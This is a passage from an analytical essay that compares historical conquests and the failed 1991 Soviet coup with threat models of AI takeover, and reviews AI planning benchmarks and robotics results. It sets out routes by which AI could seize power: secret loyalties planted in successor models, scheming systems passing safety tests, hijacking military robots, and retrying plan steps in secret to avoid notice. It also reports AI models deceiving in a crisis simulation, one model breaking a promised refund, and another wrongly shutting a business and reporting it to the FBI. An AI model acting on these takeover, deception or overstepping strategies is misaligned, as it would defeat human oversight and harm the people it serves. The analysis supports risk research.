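The Mapuche case also shows that different forms of cooperation have different weaknesses. The Inca emperor could direct far more people than any Mapuche leader, so he was a far more valuable hostage.

### Which advantages could replace others

Restall and the military historian quoted under Kokotajlo's post disagree about how the factors combined. Restall names disease, indigenous disunity and steel, and thinks that without any one of them the expeditions would very probably have failed. That makes the three complements. The military historian thinks that steel, horses, ships, disciplined formations or germs would each have given the invaders a probably overwhelming advantage. That makes them substitutes. Four encounters help to test the two views:

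| | Spanish steel and horses | Indigenous allies | Epidemic among the defenders | Ruler or capital to seize | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenochtitlan, 1520 | Yes | Thousands | Not yet | Yes | Mexica |
| Tenochtitlan, 1521 | Yes, with warships on the lake | 50,000 or more | Yes | Yes | Spaniards and allies |
| Cajamarca, 1532 | Yes | Few | Yes | Yes | Spaniards |
| Southern Chile, 1598 to 1604 | Yes, but the Mapuche had horses too | Some | Yes | No | Mapuche |

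The two battles for Tenochtitlan are the closest to a matched comparison, since Cortés fought the same people a year apart. He lost in 1520 despite having steel and horses. When he won in 1521 he had many more allies, but he also had warships and fresh supplies, and his enemies had been through an epidemic, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

Steel and allies seem to have been complements. The Spaniards could break an enemy line but not surround a city as large as Tenochtitlan, while Tlaxcala had the warriors but had never taken the city without the Spaniards. Interpreters complemented both, because Cortés couldn't have negotiated an alliance without them.

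At Cajamarca, surprise and a good plan made up for a lack of allies, but only for a time, and only because one man, Atahualpa, held so much authority. As in Mexico, the Spaniards needed indigenous support to take Cuzco and to hold it against Manco Inca. Disease and political division could partly substitute for each other, since either could weaken an empire from within, and Mexico was already divided before smallpox arrived.

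These four encounters leave out most of the expeditions that failed. In his post, Kokotajlo denied that the conquistadors had failed many times and succeeded only a few. Restall says that failures outnumbered successes, and gives examples from Yucatán, the mountains of Oaxaca and the Amazon. In a later talk, Kokotajlo mentioned perhaps six to twelve parties that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, but he pointed out that there was no third empire of that size to conquer. That is a fair distinction, but in Yucatán and Oaxaca the Spaniards did find people they wanted to rule, and at first they failed to conquer them.

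The failures matter a great deal when estimating one expedition's chances, but much less when estimating the chances of a society that can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, a single expedition would probably fail, but ten would have an 89% chance of at least one success. So Townsend can be right that Europeans would have conquered Mexico sooner or later even if Restall is right that most expeditions failed. This calculation assumes that defenders learn nothing from earlier attacks, but the Mapuche learned a great deal from them.

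## The failed Soviet coup of August 1991

In August 1991 senior Soviet officials captured their president, Mikhail Gorbachev. Pizarro had given orders through a captured ruler for months, but Gorbachev refused to cooperate and the coup collapsed within three days. The plotters included the heads of the KGB (the Soviet security and intelligence service), the defence ministry and the interior ministry. Their main opponent, Boris Yeltsin, had become president of Russia, the largest Soviet republic, only that summer and had almost no troops of his own.

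The case is a useful matched comparison because both sides came from the same state, knew the same institutions and competed for soldiers from the same army. The plotters had far more force and probably better information, yet they lost. The Los Angeles Times' *How We Got Here* (1991), which reconstructed the events a few weeks later, called the coup "a plot that should have succeeded".

### Three days in Moscow

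Gorbachev was due to sign a treaty on 20 August that would have given the republics more power. To stop the signing, the plotters confined him to his holiday home in Crimea. On the morning of 19 August, state television interrupted its usual programmes with *Swan Lake* and announced that Gorbachev was ill and an emergency committee had taken over (Savranskaya, 2011, *The August 1991 Coup in Moscow, 20 Years Later*), and tanks drove into Moscow.

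The plotters didn't arrest Yeltsin. KGB troops were waiting near his country house that morning, but they let him drive to the White House, the Russian parliament building, where the telephones still worked. He climbed onto an armoured vehicle and urged people to resist. Demonstrators surrounded the tanks outside.

Yeltsin's side had not planned any of this. *The Russian White House under Siege* (2019), a memoir by someone who was in the building, recounts Yeltsin's legal adviser joking that they had expected a coup for at least ten months and, of course, had made no preparations.

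At five that afternoon the plotters held a press conference. According to Time's *Postmortem Anatomy of A Coup*, they seemed nervous and half apologetic, and claimed that Gorbachev was too tired and ill to govern. BreakingNews.ie's *Russia marks 30th anniversary of failed coup that preceded collapse of USSR* says that some of them couldn't stop their hands from trembling, and that state television showed footage of them that evening alongside footage of Yeltsin on his tank. The plotters controlled the television service but didn't monitor it closely. The Moscow Times (2018) describes how a young newsreader used this to tell millions of people that Yeltsin was leading a revolt.

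The plotters planned to storm the White House on the night of 20 August but cancelled the attack at the last moment. Savranskaya says key army units ultimately disobeyed orders and sided with the opposition. The next day the defence minister withdrew his troops, and the coup was over.

Despite the KGB's information, the plotters predicted people badly. Savranskaya reports that the resistance from Gorbachev, the Russian opposition and foreign governments surprised them. They also had less physical competence than it seemed, because every order to attack had to pass through officers and tank crews who could refuse.

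### A coup as a coordination game

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains such outcomes with a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. An officer who hears that a coup has begun may prefer one side, but above all he wants to avoid ending up on the losing side or ordering his soldiers to fire on their comrades. So each officer tries to guess what the others will do.

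Suppose there are only two officers. A prefers the government and B prefers the plotters. The numbers below are invented, and the first in each cell is how much A values the outcome.

| | B backs the plotters | B backs the government |
|---|---|---|
| **A backs the plotters** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A backs the government** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both officers back the same side, whether the plotters or the government, neither gains by switching alone, because the switcher's payoff would fall to zero. The game therefore has two stable equilibria, and the officers' preferences don't determine which one they end up in.

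Their expectations do. Let *p* be the probability, in A's opinion, that B will back the plotters. A expects a payoff of 2*p* from joining them and 3(1 − *p*) from staying loyal, so he joins if

2*p* > 3(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.6

The same calculation for B, who likes the plotters, gives *p* > 0.4. Sympathy therefore decides what an officer does only when he is quite unsure what the others will do. If he is 80% confident that the coup will win support, he joins it whether or not he likes the plotters.

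This is why plotters try to make success look certain, which Singh calls "making a fact". They seize a radio station and announce that they have already won. In Filan's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview with the AI researcher, Davidson gives another example from Singh's book. The plotters call the top generals to a meeting and tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup. Each general sees that nobody objects, which makes the claim believable.

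According to Singh, Yeltsin won this contest. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) summarises how Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting in large numbers. Much of this was misinformation, but the plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey, so they called off the attack.

### Grievances and firepower

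Singh contrasts his theory with two older ones. The first treats a coup as a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins. Orbach associates this view with the strategist Edward Luttwak, whose handbook on coups emphasises speed, secrecy and tactics. The second treats a coup as a violent election, whose outcome depends on how many people share the plotters' grievances.

To test these theories, Singh collected data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews. He studied the Soviet attempt and seven attempts in Ghana in detail. Most of the Ghanaian officers told him their political beliefs had little effect on which side they took. They were also unwilling to sacrifice their soldiers for a lost cause, which helps explain why coups usually involve few deaths. In his data, coups succeeded more often when senior officers led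 them and when earlier coups in the same country had succeeded. Both patterns fit the theory, because a general who claims to have the army behind him is more believable than a captain who does, and past successes make another seem likely.

But the statistics also fit other explanations. In a review also titled *Seizing Power*, Sutton (2016) points out that generals may succeed more often simply because they command more troops. The Soviet coup helps somewhat here, since its leaders had both rank and troops and still failed. The commander of the air force opposed the coup, so Beth Rabinowitz overstates its support when she writes in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* that all the high-level officers backed it, but the plotters clearly had a much better starting position than most.

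Rabinowitz also questions one of the Ghanaian cases. Singh thinks a 1967 coup attempt nearly succeeded because the plotters controlled what people heard, but it ended when loyal mid-level officers arrested them. The officers' loyalty seems to have mattered more to the outcome than the plotters' messaging.

Orbach objects that ideology matters more than Singh allows. In July 1944, German officers tried to kill Hitler and take over the state, and told their colleagues that the whole army had joined them. Once the radio announced that Hitler was alive, few believed the officers' claim, because everyone assumed that soldiers would not turn against him. In Tokyo in 1936, a revolt by junior officers was doomed once the emperor, whom even the rebels considered divine, ordered the army to suppress it. These cases show that beliefs matter, but the same game can explain them. Ideology changes what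 officers expect of one another, and when an emperor gives an order, they all learn at once which side the others will take.

The Turkish coup attempt of 2016 fits Singh's advice to plotters less well. The rebels seized a major television station and announced their victory, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach concludes that plotters in a modern country can no longer monopolise information, and that Singh was too quick to dismiss civilians.

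Civilians probably mattered in Moscow too, if only because soldiers would have had to kill them to take the White House. But *Eternal Russia* (1994), which includes an eyewitness account, stresses the limited response to Yeltsin's call for a general strike and gives more weight to the plotters' inefficiency. This is the main alternative to Singh's explanation, and more competent plotters might well have won with the same tanks. The two explanations are hard to separate, though, because blunders such as leaving Yeltsin free and appearing with trembling hands hurt the coup largely by making officers doubt that it would succeed.

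Capozza presents a later model in *When Coups Win*, arguing that plotters strike as soon as their chances justify the risk of being hanged, so the success rate of coups reflects how much risk plotters accept rather than how strong the government is. If this is right, a technology that made coups easier might lead to more attempts without raising the share that succeed.

### Soldiers who can't refuse

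Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the need for the human cooperation that the Soviet plotters failed to get. Even a dictator today depends on soldiers, officials and workers, whose reluctance to carry out illegal orders limits what he can do. If AI systems and robots could replace all of them, he could choose systems loyal to him alone. The paper concerns AI that surpasses top human experts and robots that fully replace soldiers, both well beyond what existed when it was written.

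They describe several ways one person could gain control of such a force. A head of state could insist that military robots obey his orders. The chief executive of an AI company could have its systems build a secret loyalty to him into their successors, which might later design or run the army's robots. Someone with exclusive access to superhuman hacking skills could take over robots the army already used. A company with automated factories could build its own weapons in secret, whereas today the work would involve too many people to stay hidden.

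The Soviet plotters would have needed only the first of these. Their defence minister already had the authority to order an attack, but he couldn't rely on people to carry it out. Obedient machines would have removed that doubt, and reports of mass desertions would have made no sense.

Automation also affects the people who remain. The earlier calculation works for a whole army if *p* is the share of its forces that an officer expects to back the plotters. Suppose that a share *q* of the forces consists of machines certain to obey the plotters, and that the officer expects a share *h* of the human forces to join them. Then

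*p* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*h*

An officer who dislikes the coup still joins if *p* > 0.6. Without machines, he has to expect more than 60% of his colleagues to join. If machines make up 40% of the forces, he has to expect only more than a third of his colleagues to join. If machines make up 70%, he joins even if he expects no colleague to, so the plotters no longer need to bluff.

They may need far fewer machines than that. Forethought notes that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Ten soldiers would have no chance against an army under either of Lanchester's laws, but most of the army didn't fight. Davidson told Filan that 10% of the machines might be enough if they were secretly loyal to the plotters and the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

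People who take power must also keep it. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually gave way to a more democratic one because people throughout society had stopped cooperating. Rulers who could replace striking workers with machines would have less reason to give in.

Engineers could build military AI that refuses to take part in a coup. Forethought recommends training it to obey the law, buying it from several independent suppliers, dividing control among many officers and fitting off-switches that people can operate. These measures could help a great deal, but August 1991 shows that it can be hard to tell what the law requires. The plotters said that Gorbachev was ill and that his vice-president was lawfully taking over. A law-abiding robot would have had to find out whether Gorbachev was really ill, and Forethought warns that AI systems may know less about a situation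 than people do and be easier to fool.

Another objection is that armies would automate gradually and still need people to repair, supply and command the machines. Mechanics could stop an automated army by refusing to work, though probably not within the few days a coup takes. Hadshar has since warned that gradual changes, such as growing inequality and AI that erodes people's ability to understand the world, could be as dangerous as a sudden seizure of power.

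### Agents that act for themselves

Forethought is mainly concerned with people who use AI, but much of its argument also applies to agents with goals of their own. It compares secret loyalties, which a person plants in an AI system, to scheming, in which a system acquires its own aims by accident during training and hides them from the people who train it. Robots with either kind of hidden aim could pass their safety tests and later turn on the people they were supposed to serve. Agents could also hack military machines without any human leader.

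Agents would find the route that relies on authority harder. A president can openly demand obedient robots, but an AI system would have to get them by deception or through a person who believed he was in charge. A commenter in the online discussion *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human plotter could easily become that person, because he would have to trust AI systems to seize power for him and could hardly use people to keep them in check. Forethought accepts that such a coup might last only until the systems took power for themselves.

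Agents might also face a coordination game. An agent that expected humans to shut it down unless enough others joined a revolt would have the same reason to wait as a hesitant officer. Copies of one system might predict one another more easily than officers can, but if developers had trained them differently or kept them from communicating, they couldn't be certain what the others would do. That uncertainty would give people a chance to stop a revolt before it spread, much as Yeltsin did by making soldiers doubt the plotters.

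Commanders control armed people only as long as those people expect one another to obey. In 1991 that expectation failed, and the coup leaders could no longer use the hundreds of tanks they had sent. As machines that obey without considering what others will do make up more of a force, its commanders depend less on such expectations, and it matters more who can give the machines orders or switch them off.

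## AI planning in games and in open-ended tasks

Chess mostly tests how well each side plans. Neither player can recruit allies, and the pieces always obey, whereas the plotters in Moscow couldn't be sure that their tank crews would. Players can also vary the strength of an army separately from the skill of its commander. By an old custom, a much stronger player gives "odds" by starting without a piece. Chess programs, or engines, have long been better than any human, so an engine that gives odds has the better plans and the weaker army.

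### Engines that start without a piece

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal tested how much extra material an amateur needs to beat a chess engine. He put his own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish 14's at 3549. With equal material, he could expect to win about one game in 1.3 million. When Stockfish started without its queen, he won nine games out of ten. When it started without its two bishops, he won two games and lost two. Without a rook, it beat him about 20 times before he drew, and he took some 30 more games to win. When it lacked only a knight, he lost every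 game.

He tried to avoid blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could. When Stockfish had no queen, he had 39 points to its 30 by the usual count (a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9). If both sides lost all their knights and bishops, he would have 27 to 18, so his lead would grow from 30% to 50%, and the engine would have fewer pieces to set traps with. An extra rook was less useful because it starts in a corner and usually joins the fight late. titotal concludes that a large enough advantage in resources can defeat any intelligence.

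However, Stockfish is a poor test of that claim. It looks for the move that works best against perfect replies, so it doesn't set traps that only a weak player would fall into. Commenters in the discussion *When do brains beat brawn in chess* point out that a human expert who gives odds complicates the position until the weaker player makes a mistake. One of them compares Stockfish to an AI that never sends a laboratory a dangerous recipe because it expects the staff to see through the plan.

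Engines built for odds games do much better. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, trained special versions of it using a model of how people play. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that the earlier versions played better as they examined more positions, but only up to about 800 positions per move without a queen, or 10,000 without a rook. Beyond that, they played more like ordinary engines and got worse, probably because a deeper search finds the perfect answer to a trap, so the engine rejects traps that would have fooled a human. A new search method that addressed this problem added about 150 rating points against people online. Extra calculation therefore helped only when the engine also had a realistic model of its opponent.

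Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps run these engines, reported most of the results below in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025), Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Hikaru Nakamura and Jeffery Xiong are among the world's strongest players at fast chess. Each player has about a minute for the whole game in bullet, about three minutes plus a second or two per move in the blitz games here, and 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move in classical chess.

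| Engine starts without | Opponent | Pace | Result for the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | Blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly blitz | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2166 | Classical | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Queen (opponent without a knight) | Xiong | Blitz | Lost 14–20 |
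| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet | Drew |

The engine did much worse when people had time to think and could spot more of its traps. Without a rook, it performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz but only 2321 in classical games, although it moved quickly in both. Even so, everyone who beat it in the classical games had an accuracy of at least 97% by the chess site's measure, and some players lost with 90% or more. Kaufman estimates that in classical chess a player needs a rating of about 2400 to break even against it with an extra rook, and about 2600 with an extra knight.

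The engine runs out of ways to win when it has too few pieces left. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played about 15 normal games in their life describes beating it after about nine attempts when it started without its knights and bishops. Once they had exchanged another piece or two, the engine had so few possible moves that they could check each one for danger. The commenter thinks they would have lost if it had been missing a queen and a knight instead. Both handicaps are worth 12 points, but the second leaves the engine with two more pieces, and so more combinations to try.

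Over a wide range, then, better planning can make up for less material, and more material for worse planning. At the extreme a player needs both, because someone with only a king can't win, however well they calculate. The value of extra material also depends on the skill of the player who has it. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, values an extra knight at around 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is nearly a master but perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. If the same holds outside chess, an advantage in soldiers and machines is worth much less to people who don't know how to use it.

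### Agents with slower reactions

Video games add speed and teamwork. In Capture the Flag, a mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena, two teams try to take each other's flags, and players can tag opponents to send them back to their starting points. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents that the AI company DeepMind trained with only the screen image and the game's points as input. The map changed from match to match, so memorising one layout did not help. On average, two agents captured 16 more flags per game than two humans.

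Some of this advantage came from a simple, simulated form of physical competence. The agents responded to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans, and 80% of their tags hit, compared with 48%. When the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents won less often but still more often than people did. In a later *Capture the Flag* experiment (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), the researchers trained agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players won 21% of their games against these agents, even though both sides tagged opponents about equally often.

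Reflexes and aim therefore explain only part of the result. The rest came from navigating an unfamiliar map, choosing when to attack or defend, and working with a teammate. The experiments don't separate planning from cooperation. Two professional games testers, who could talk to each other freely, practised for twelve hours against the same pair of agents. They still won only 25% of the games, although the agents could neither talk nor learn during that time.

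DeepMind's next system, AlphaStar, played StarCraft II, in which a player builds an economy and commands hundreds of units while seeing only part of the map. According to *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind limited the system to 22 actions every five seconds and made it view the map through a movable camera, as people do. AlphaStar still ranked above 99.8% of players.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that imitating recorded human games was enough to put AlphaStar above 84% of players before it began to practise against other agents. In a simplified version of the training, they also varied the limit on how fast the agents could act. A much tighter limit made the agents considerably weaker, but a looser one also made them somewhat weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents allowed to act faster spent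 more of their training on controlling units precisely and less on learning varied strategies.

It is unclear whether the limit on AlphaStar's actions made the contest fair. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* explains that a count of actions ignores how accurately a player clicks and whether the actions matter in combat. One professional found AlphaStar's control excellent but not superhuman, while another could still spot weaknesses in its play. Its online opponents didn't know they were facing AlphaStar, so they couldn't study those weaknesses and return to exploit them, as the Mapuche had decades to do against the Spaniards.

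### What a board leaves out

Planning is easier in games than in open-ended tasks for several reasons. The rules of chess are fixed and both players see the whole board, so an engine can work out exactly what position a move will produce. It can also practise as often as its developers like, whereas nobody can repeatedly rehearse a war against the real enemy. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, one commenter argues that someone far cleverer than a meteorologist might still be no better at predicting the weather on a particular day next year, because tiny unknown differences grow so quickly. Where chance matters this much, better judgment may improve results over many contests but not determine who wins a particular one.

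Games also leave out much of what a good planner could do. In noughts and crosses, even a perfect player only draws against a competent child, because there are so few moves to choose from. A real conflict has no list of legal moves, so the weaker side can hide, lie, gather resources in secret or persuade people on the other side to defect, as Cortés did. A fast AI system also wouldn't have to wait for people to take their turn.

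titotal accepts that secrecy, betrayal and new technology would favour the more intelligent side. His case for human victory rests on catching a rogue AI early, while it still depends on people for electricity and servers and the world's armies can attack it. Critics answer that a capable AI wouldn't reveal itself before it could win. They may be right about an AI that already plans well, but a less capable one could be discovered by making a mistake or could act too soon, like many human plotters.

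People can also make moves that nobody has listed in advance. During the Second World War, Germany forged British banknotes. One commenter thinks a more ruthless campaign could have destroyed trust in money. Another replies that the government could have used tax and bank records to restore people's balances and then issued better notes. A planner who had modelled only the existing rules would have missed that response. For all these reasons, no one can use chess to work out which real-world advantage would matter as much as a queen does in the game.

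### A theorem about world models

*General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, proves that broadly competent agents must have learned a world model, but the proof relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the agent can observe the environment fully, that the environment has a finite number of states, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the probabilities of an action's possible results depend only on the current state and the action, and that they never change.

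The agent receives goals made up of as many as *n* steps. It doesn't have to be perfect, but for every goal in a large set its chance of success must come within a fixed fraction, *δ*, of the best possible chance:

*P*(success) ≥ (1 − *δ*) × *P*(success of the best possible agent)

An observer can reconstruct the model from the agent's choices. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a gate 70% of the time, but the observer doesn't know this. The observer tells the agent to pull the lever 100 times and to bet, by its first action, on whether the gate will open more than *k* times. If *k* is 20, a competent agent bets that it will, and if *k* is 95, it bets that it won't. By trying different values of *k*, the observer finds that the agent switches its bet at about 70, so the probability is about 70%. Repeating this for every state and action yields the whole world model.

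An imperfect agent may bet wrongly when the two outcomes are almost equally likely, so the observer's estimate contains an error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* notes that this error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of steps in the goal, so halving it takes goals with four times as many steps.

The theorem rules out an agent that achieves a wide range of many-step goals without information about what its actions lead to. It doesn't prove that a competent agent uses this information to plan or stores it in a form people could easily read. The proof assumes that the agent is already competent, so it doesn't show how hard such an agent would be to build.

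### Good predictions from a bad map

Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) that a system can perform very well with an incoherent world model. They trained neural networks of the kind used in language models on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks almost always produced legal turns. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that those turns implied, it included nonexistent streets, some of which passed over other streets. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, one network's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

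In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict the paths of planets, which it did accurately. When they adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravity and implied different laws for different sets of solar systems.

These results don't contradict the theorem, which applies to agents that succeed at a broad set of goals. A network that can drive across Manhattan only while every street is open succeeds at a narrow set. Detours are a good way to distinguish narrow success from broad success. They also resemble conflict more closely than normal routes do, because an opponent closes roads on purpose. However, Vafa and colleagues studied small networks with specialised training, so the results don't show how coherent the world models inside today's much larger systems are.

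### Unfamiliar rules and longer tasks

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games, tests whether an AI system can build a model of something new. The games come without instructions, so the player must work out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, reports that humans can solve every game. When it released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. By 24 July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%.

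On 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The lower score is fairer to compare with earlier results, and it is still a very large improvement in six months. The higher score suggests that much of the model's remaining difficulty was in keeping track of what it had already learned. AI systems can clearly now learn the rules of a small game, but these games have definite solutions and no one in them tries to mislead the player.

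METR, a research organisation, measures how long a task AI systems can complete. A system's "50% time horizon" is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, and over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released late that year, although a later correction reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

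METR's tasks are mostly in software and have results that a computer can check, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't show that a system can work on anything for 16 hours. In a negotiation, for example, a negotiator may not know for months whether a promise was sincere. Half of all attempts at 16-hour tasks also fail, which would matter greatly to someone who had only one chance.

### Forecasts, crises and businesses

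Forecasting tests are closer to politics. In ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems and people estimate the probability of events that haven't happened yet. The Brier score for each question is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.101 for the best AI system and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Newer systems may have closed that gap.

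Even a system that beat the superforecasters would have shown only part of what a planner needs. Forecasters estimate what will happen, but a planner also has to estimate what would happen if it took a particular action, and how people would respond once they noticed. It also has to work out which questions to ask, whereas forecasters are given theirs. The Soviet plotters' worst mistakes concerned questions they seem not to have taken seriously, such as what they would do if Gorbachev refused to cooperate.

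In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of opposing states in a nuclear crisis, where they could act on their predictions. The models reasoned about their opponents' beliefs, judged their own strategic abilities and, without being told to, tried to deceive by signalling intentions they didn't mean to carry out. These are the skills that world-modelling and cooperation share.

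The models' statecraft was less impressive. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Mutual credibility made conflicts escalate faster, although much of deterrence theory says it should deter attacks. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence but never chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under severe pressure. Since their opponents were also AI models, threats that failed in the simulation might have worked on a frightened human government. The study is good evidence that the models can reason about other minds, but it doesn't show whether they can predict real leaders accurately.

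Simulated businesses test whether an agent can follow a sensible plan over time. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs had language models run an imaginary vending machine for months of simulated time. The models had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made more money on average than the one human who tried it, but every model failed badly in some runs. In one of these, Claude wrongly concluded that the business had failed, tried to close it, and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

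Newer models are much steadier. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that, in a later version of the test, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average over a simulated year. It also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it. The model therefore showed some skill at exploiting trust as well as at running the business, although the simulated customers and suppliers were probably easier to fool than real ones.

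### How good a takeover plan would have to be

Agents that wanted to overpower people would need to predict the important things better than their opponents could, but they wouldn't need a perfect model of the world. People often predict badly. The Soviet plotters misjudged almost everyone despite having the KGB's information, and Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he landed.

Planning in games and open-ended tasks is the best reason to think that AI systems are getting close to being able to overpower humans. Chess engines show how far a planner can get by anticipating human mistakes, even with much less material. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark went from nearly impossible for AI systems to mostly solved within six months. AI systems also reason about deception without being told to, and they improve so fast that some tests become useless before researchers can replace them.

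On the opposite reading, the tests leave out most of what makes a takeover hard. A system that solves unfamiliar games and finishes long software tasks has not shown that it can predict how an army would react to an unprecedented event. Its opponents would keep changing the situation deliberately. Errors would also accumulate. If a plan had ten stages, each with a 50% chance of success and no second attempt, it would succeed about one time in 1,000.

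That calculation depends a lot on whether the agents could try again. With three independent attempts at each stage, the chance of passing a stage rises to 87.5%, and the chance of completing all ten rises to 26%. Agents that could fail unnoticed would therefore need much less foresight than agents whose first mistake alerted everybody. Current evidence gives little reason to expect AI systems to succeed at a long plan that has to work the first time, but it is less reassuring about plans made of small steps they could retry in secret.

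Several agents could also check one another's predictions, which would catch some errors unless they all made the same ones. But outside a game, someone or something would still have to carry out the plan, and robots can break down or people can refuse. A chess engine doesn't have this problem, because once it chooses a move, the piece goes where it should.

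## Robots, drones and persuaded people

Artificial agents could carry out a plan in the physical world by controlling robots, taking over existing networked machines, or getting people to do the work.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Factory robots have long been good at repeating one movement when engineers have fixed the position of every part. Homes are harder because every kitchen is different. Researchers now train general robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

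The company Physical Intelligence tested one of these models in three real homes that were not in its training data. *π0.5* (2025) reports that the robots consistently succeeded at tasks such as putting dishes in a sink and items in a drawer. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later model can operate an espresso machine, peel vegetables and fold boxes without extra training for each task. The later model also folded a T-shirt with a robot that had never been trained to fold laundry, and did about as well as expert human operators on their first attempts at steering that robot by remote control.

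Some of this progress comes from better world-modelling. In π0.7, a second model generates pictures of how the scene should look a few moments later, and the main model chooses movements to bring that about. The pictures show details that an instruction like "open the fridge door" leaves out, such as how to grip the handle. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a similar system at Google, in which one model reasons about the scene and another controls the robot.

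Robots still need help with some new tasks. A person had to talk π0.7 through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, though the researchers could then use the coaching to train it to work alone. The developers also ran these tests themselves, on tasks they chose. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports much more uneven results for the older π0.5, even on tasks it had trained for. The model always succeeded at pressing buttons and taking meat off a grill, but it put groceries in a cupboard only 28% of the time. It never managed to fit an object onto a square peg or put a shape into a shape sorter, so precise fitting seems to be a particular weakness.

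### Sixty tasks in simulated rooms

*WorldLeague* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) compared 13 AI systems on 60 tasks with simulated robots. In one task, the robot had to turn a cutting board to fit it into a narrow slot. In another, it looked over nine food items before learning which ones to deliver. Eight systems were general AI models, which chose each grasp and movement while separate software carried it out. The other five were robot models that controlled the movements themselves.

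Claude Fable 5.2 completed the most tasks (13), followed by GPT-6.1-Sol with nine and GPT-6-Astra with eight. Each of these scores includes one task whose goal was already met at the start. Together, the 13 systems completed 16 of the other 59 tasks, and no system made any progress on 27 of the 59. A version of π0.5 completed three. Seven tasks tested whether a system could foresee the physical consequences of its actions, for example by building a stable tower, and only one system completed any of them.

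The general models often understood a scene without being able to change it. After each attempt, Zhou and colleagues asked them questions about the room and what had happened. The models answered every question correctly in 347 attempts, but made no progress towards the physical goal in 249 of them. Understanding seems to have helped somewhat, since the models made at least some progress in 28% of the 347 attempts, compared with 12% of the rest.

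The general models were also bad at judging when they had finished. They ended 279 attempts by declaring the task complete, but had achieved the goal in only 41 of them. A long plan would soon fail if the agent kept building on steps it hadn't completed. The models were also too slow for a simulated world that kept changing while they worked out what to do. GPT-6.1-Sol spent about 15 minutes per task on computing alone, and a human opponent could keep acting during that time.

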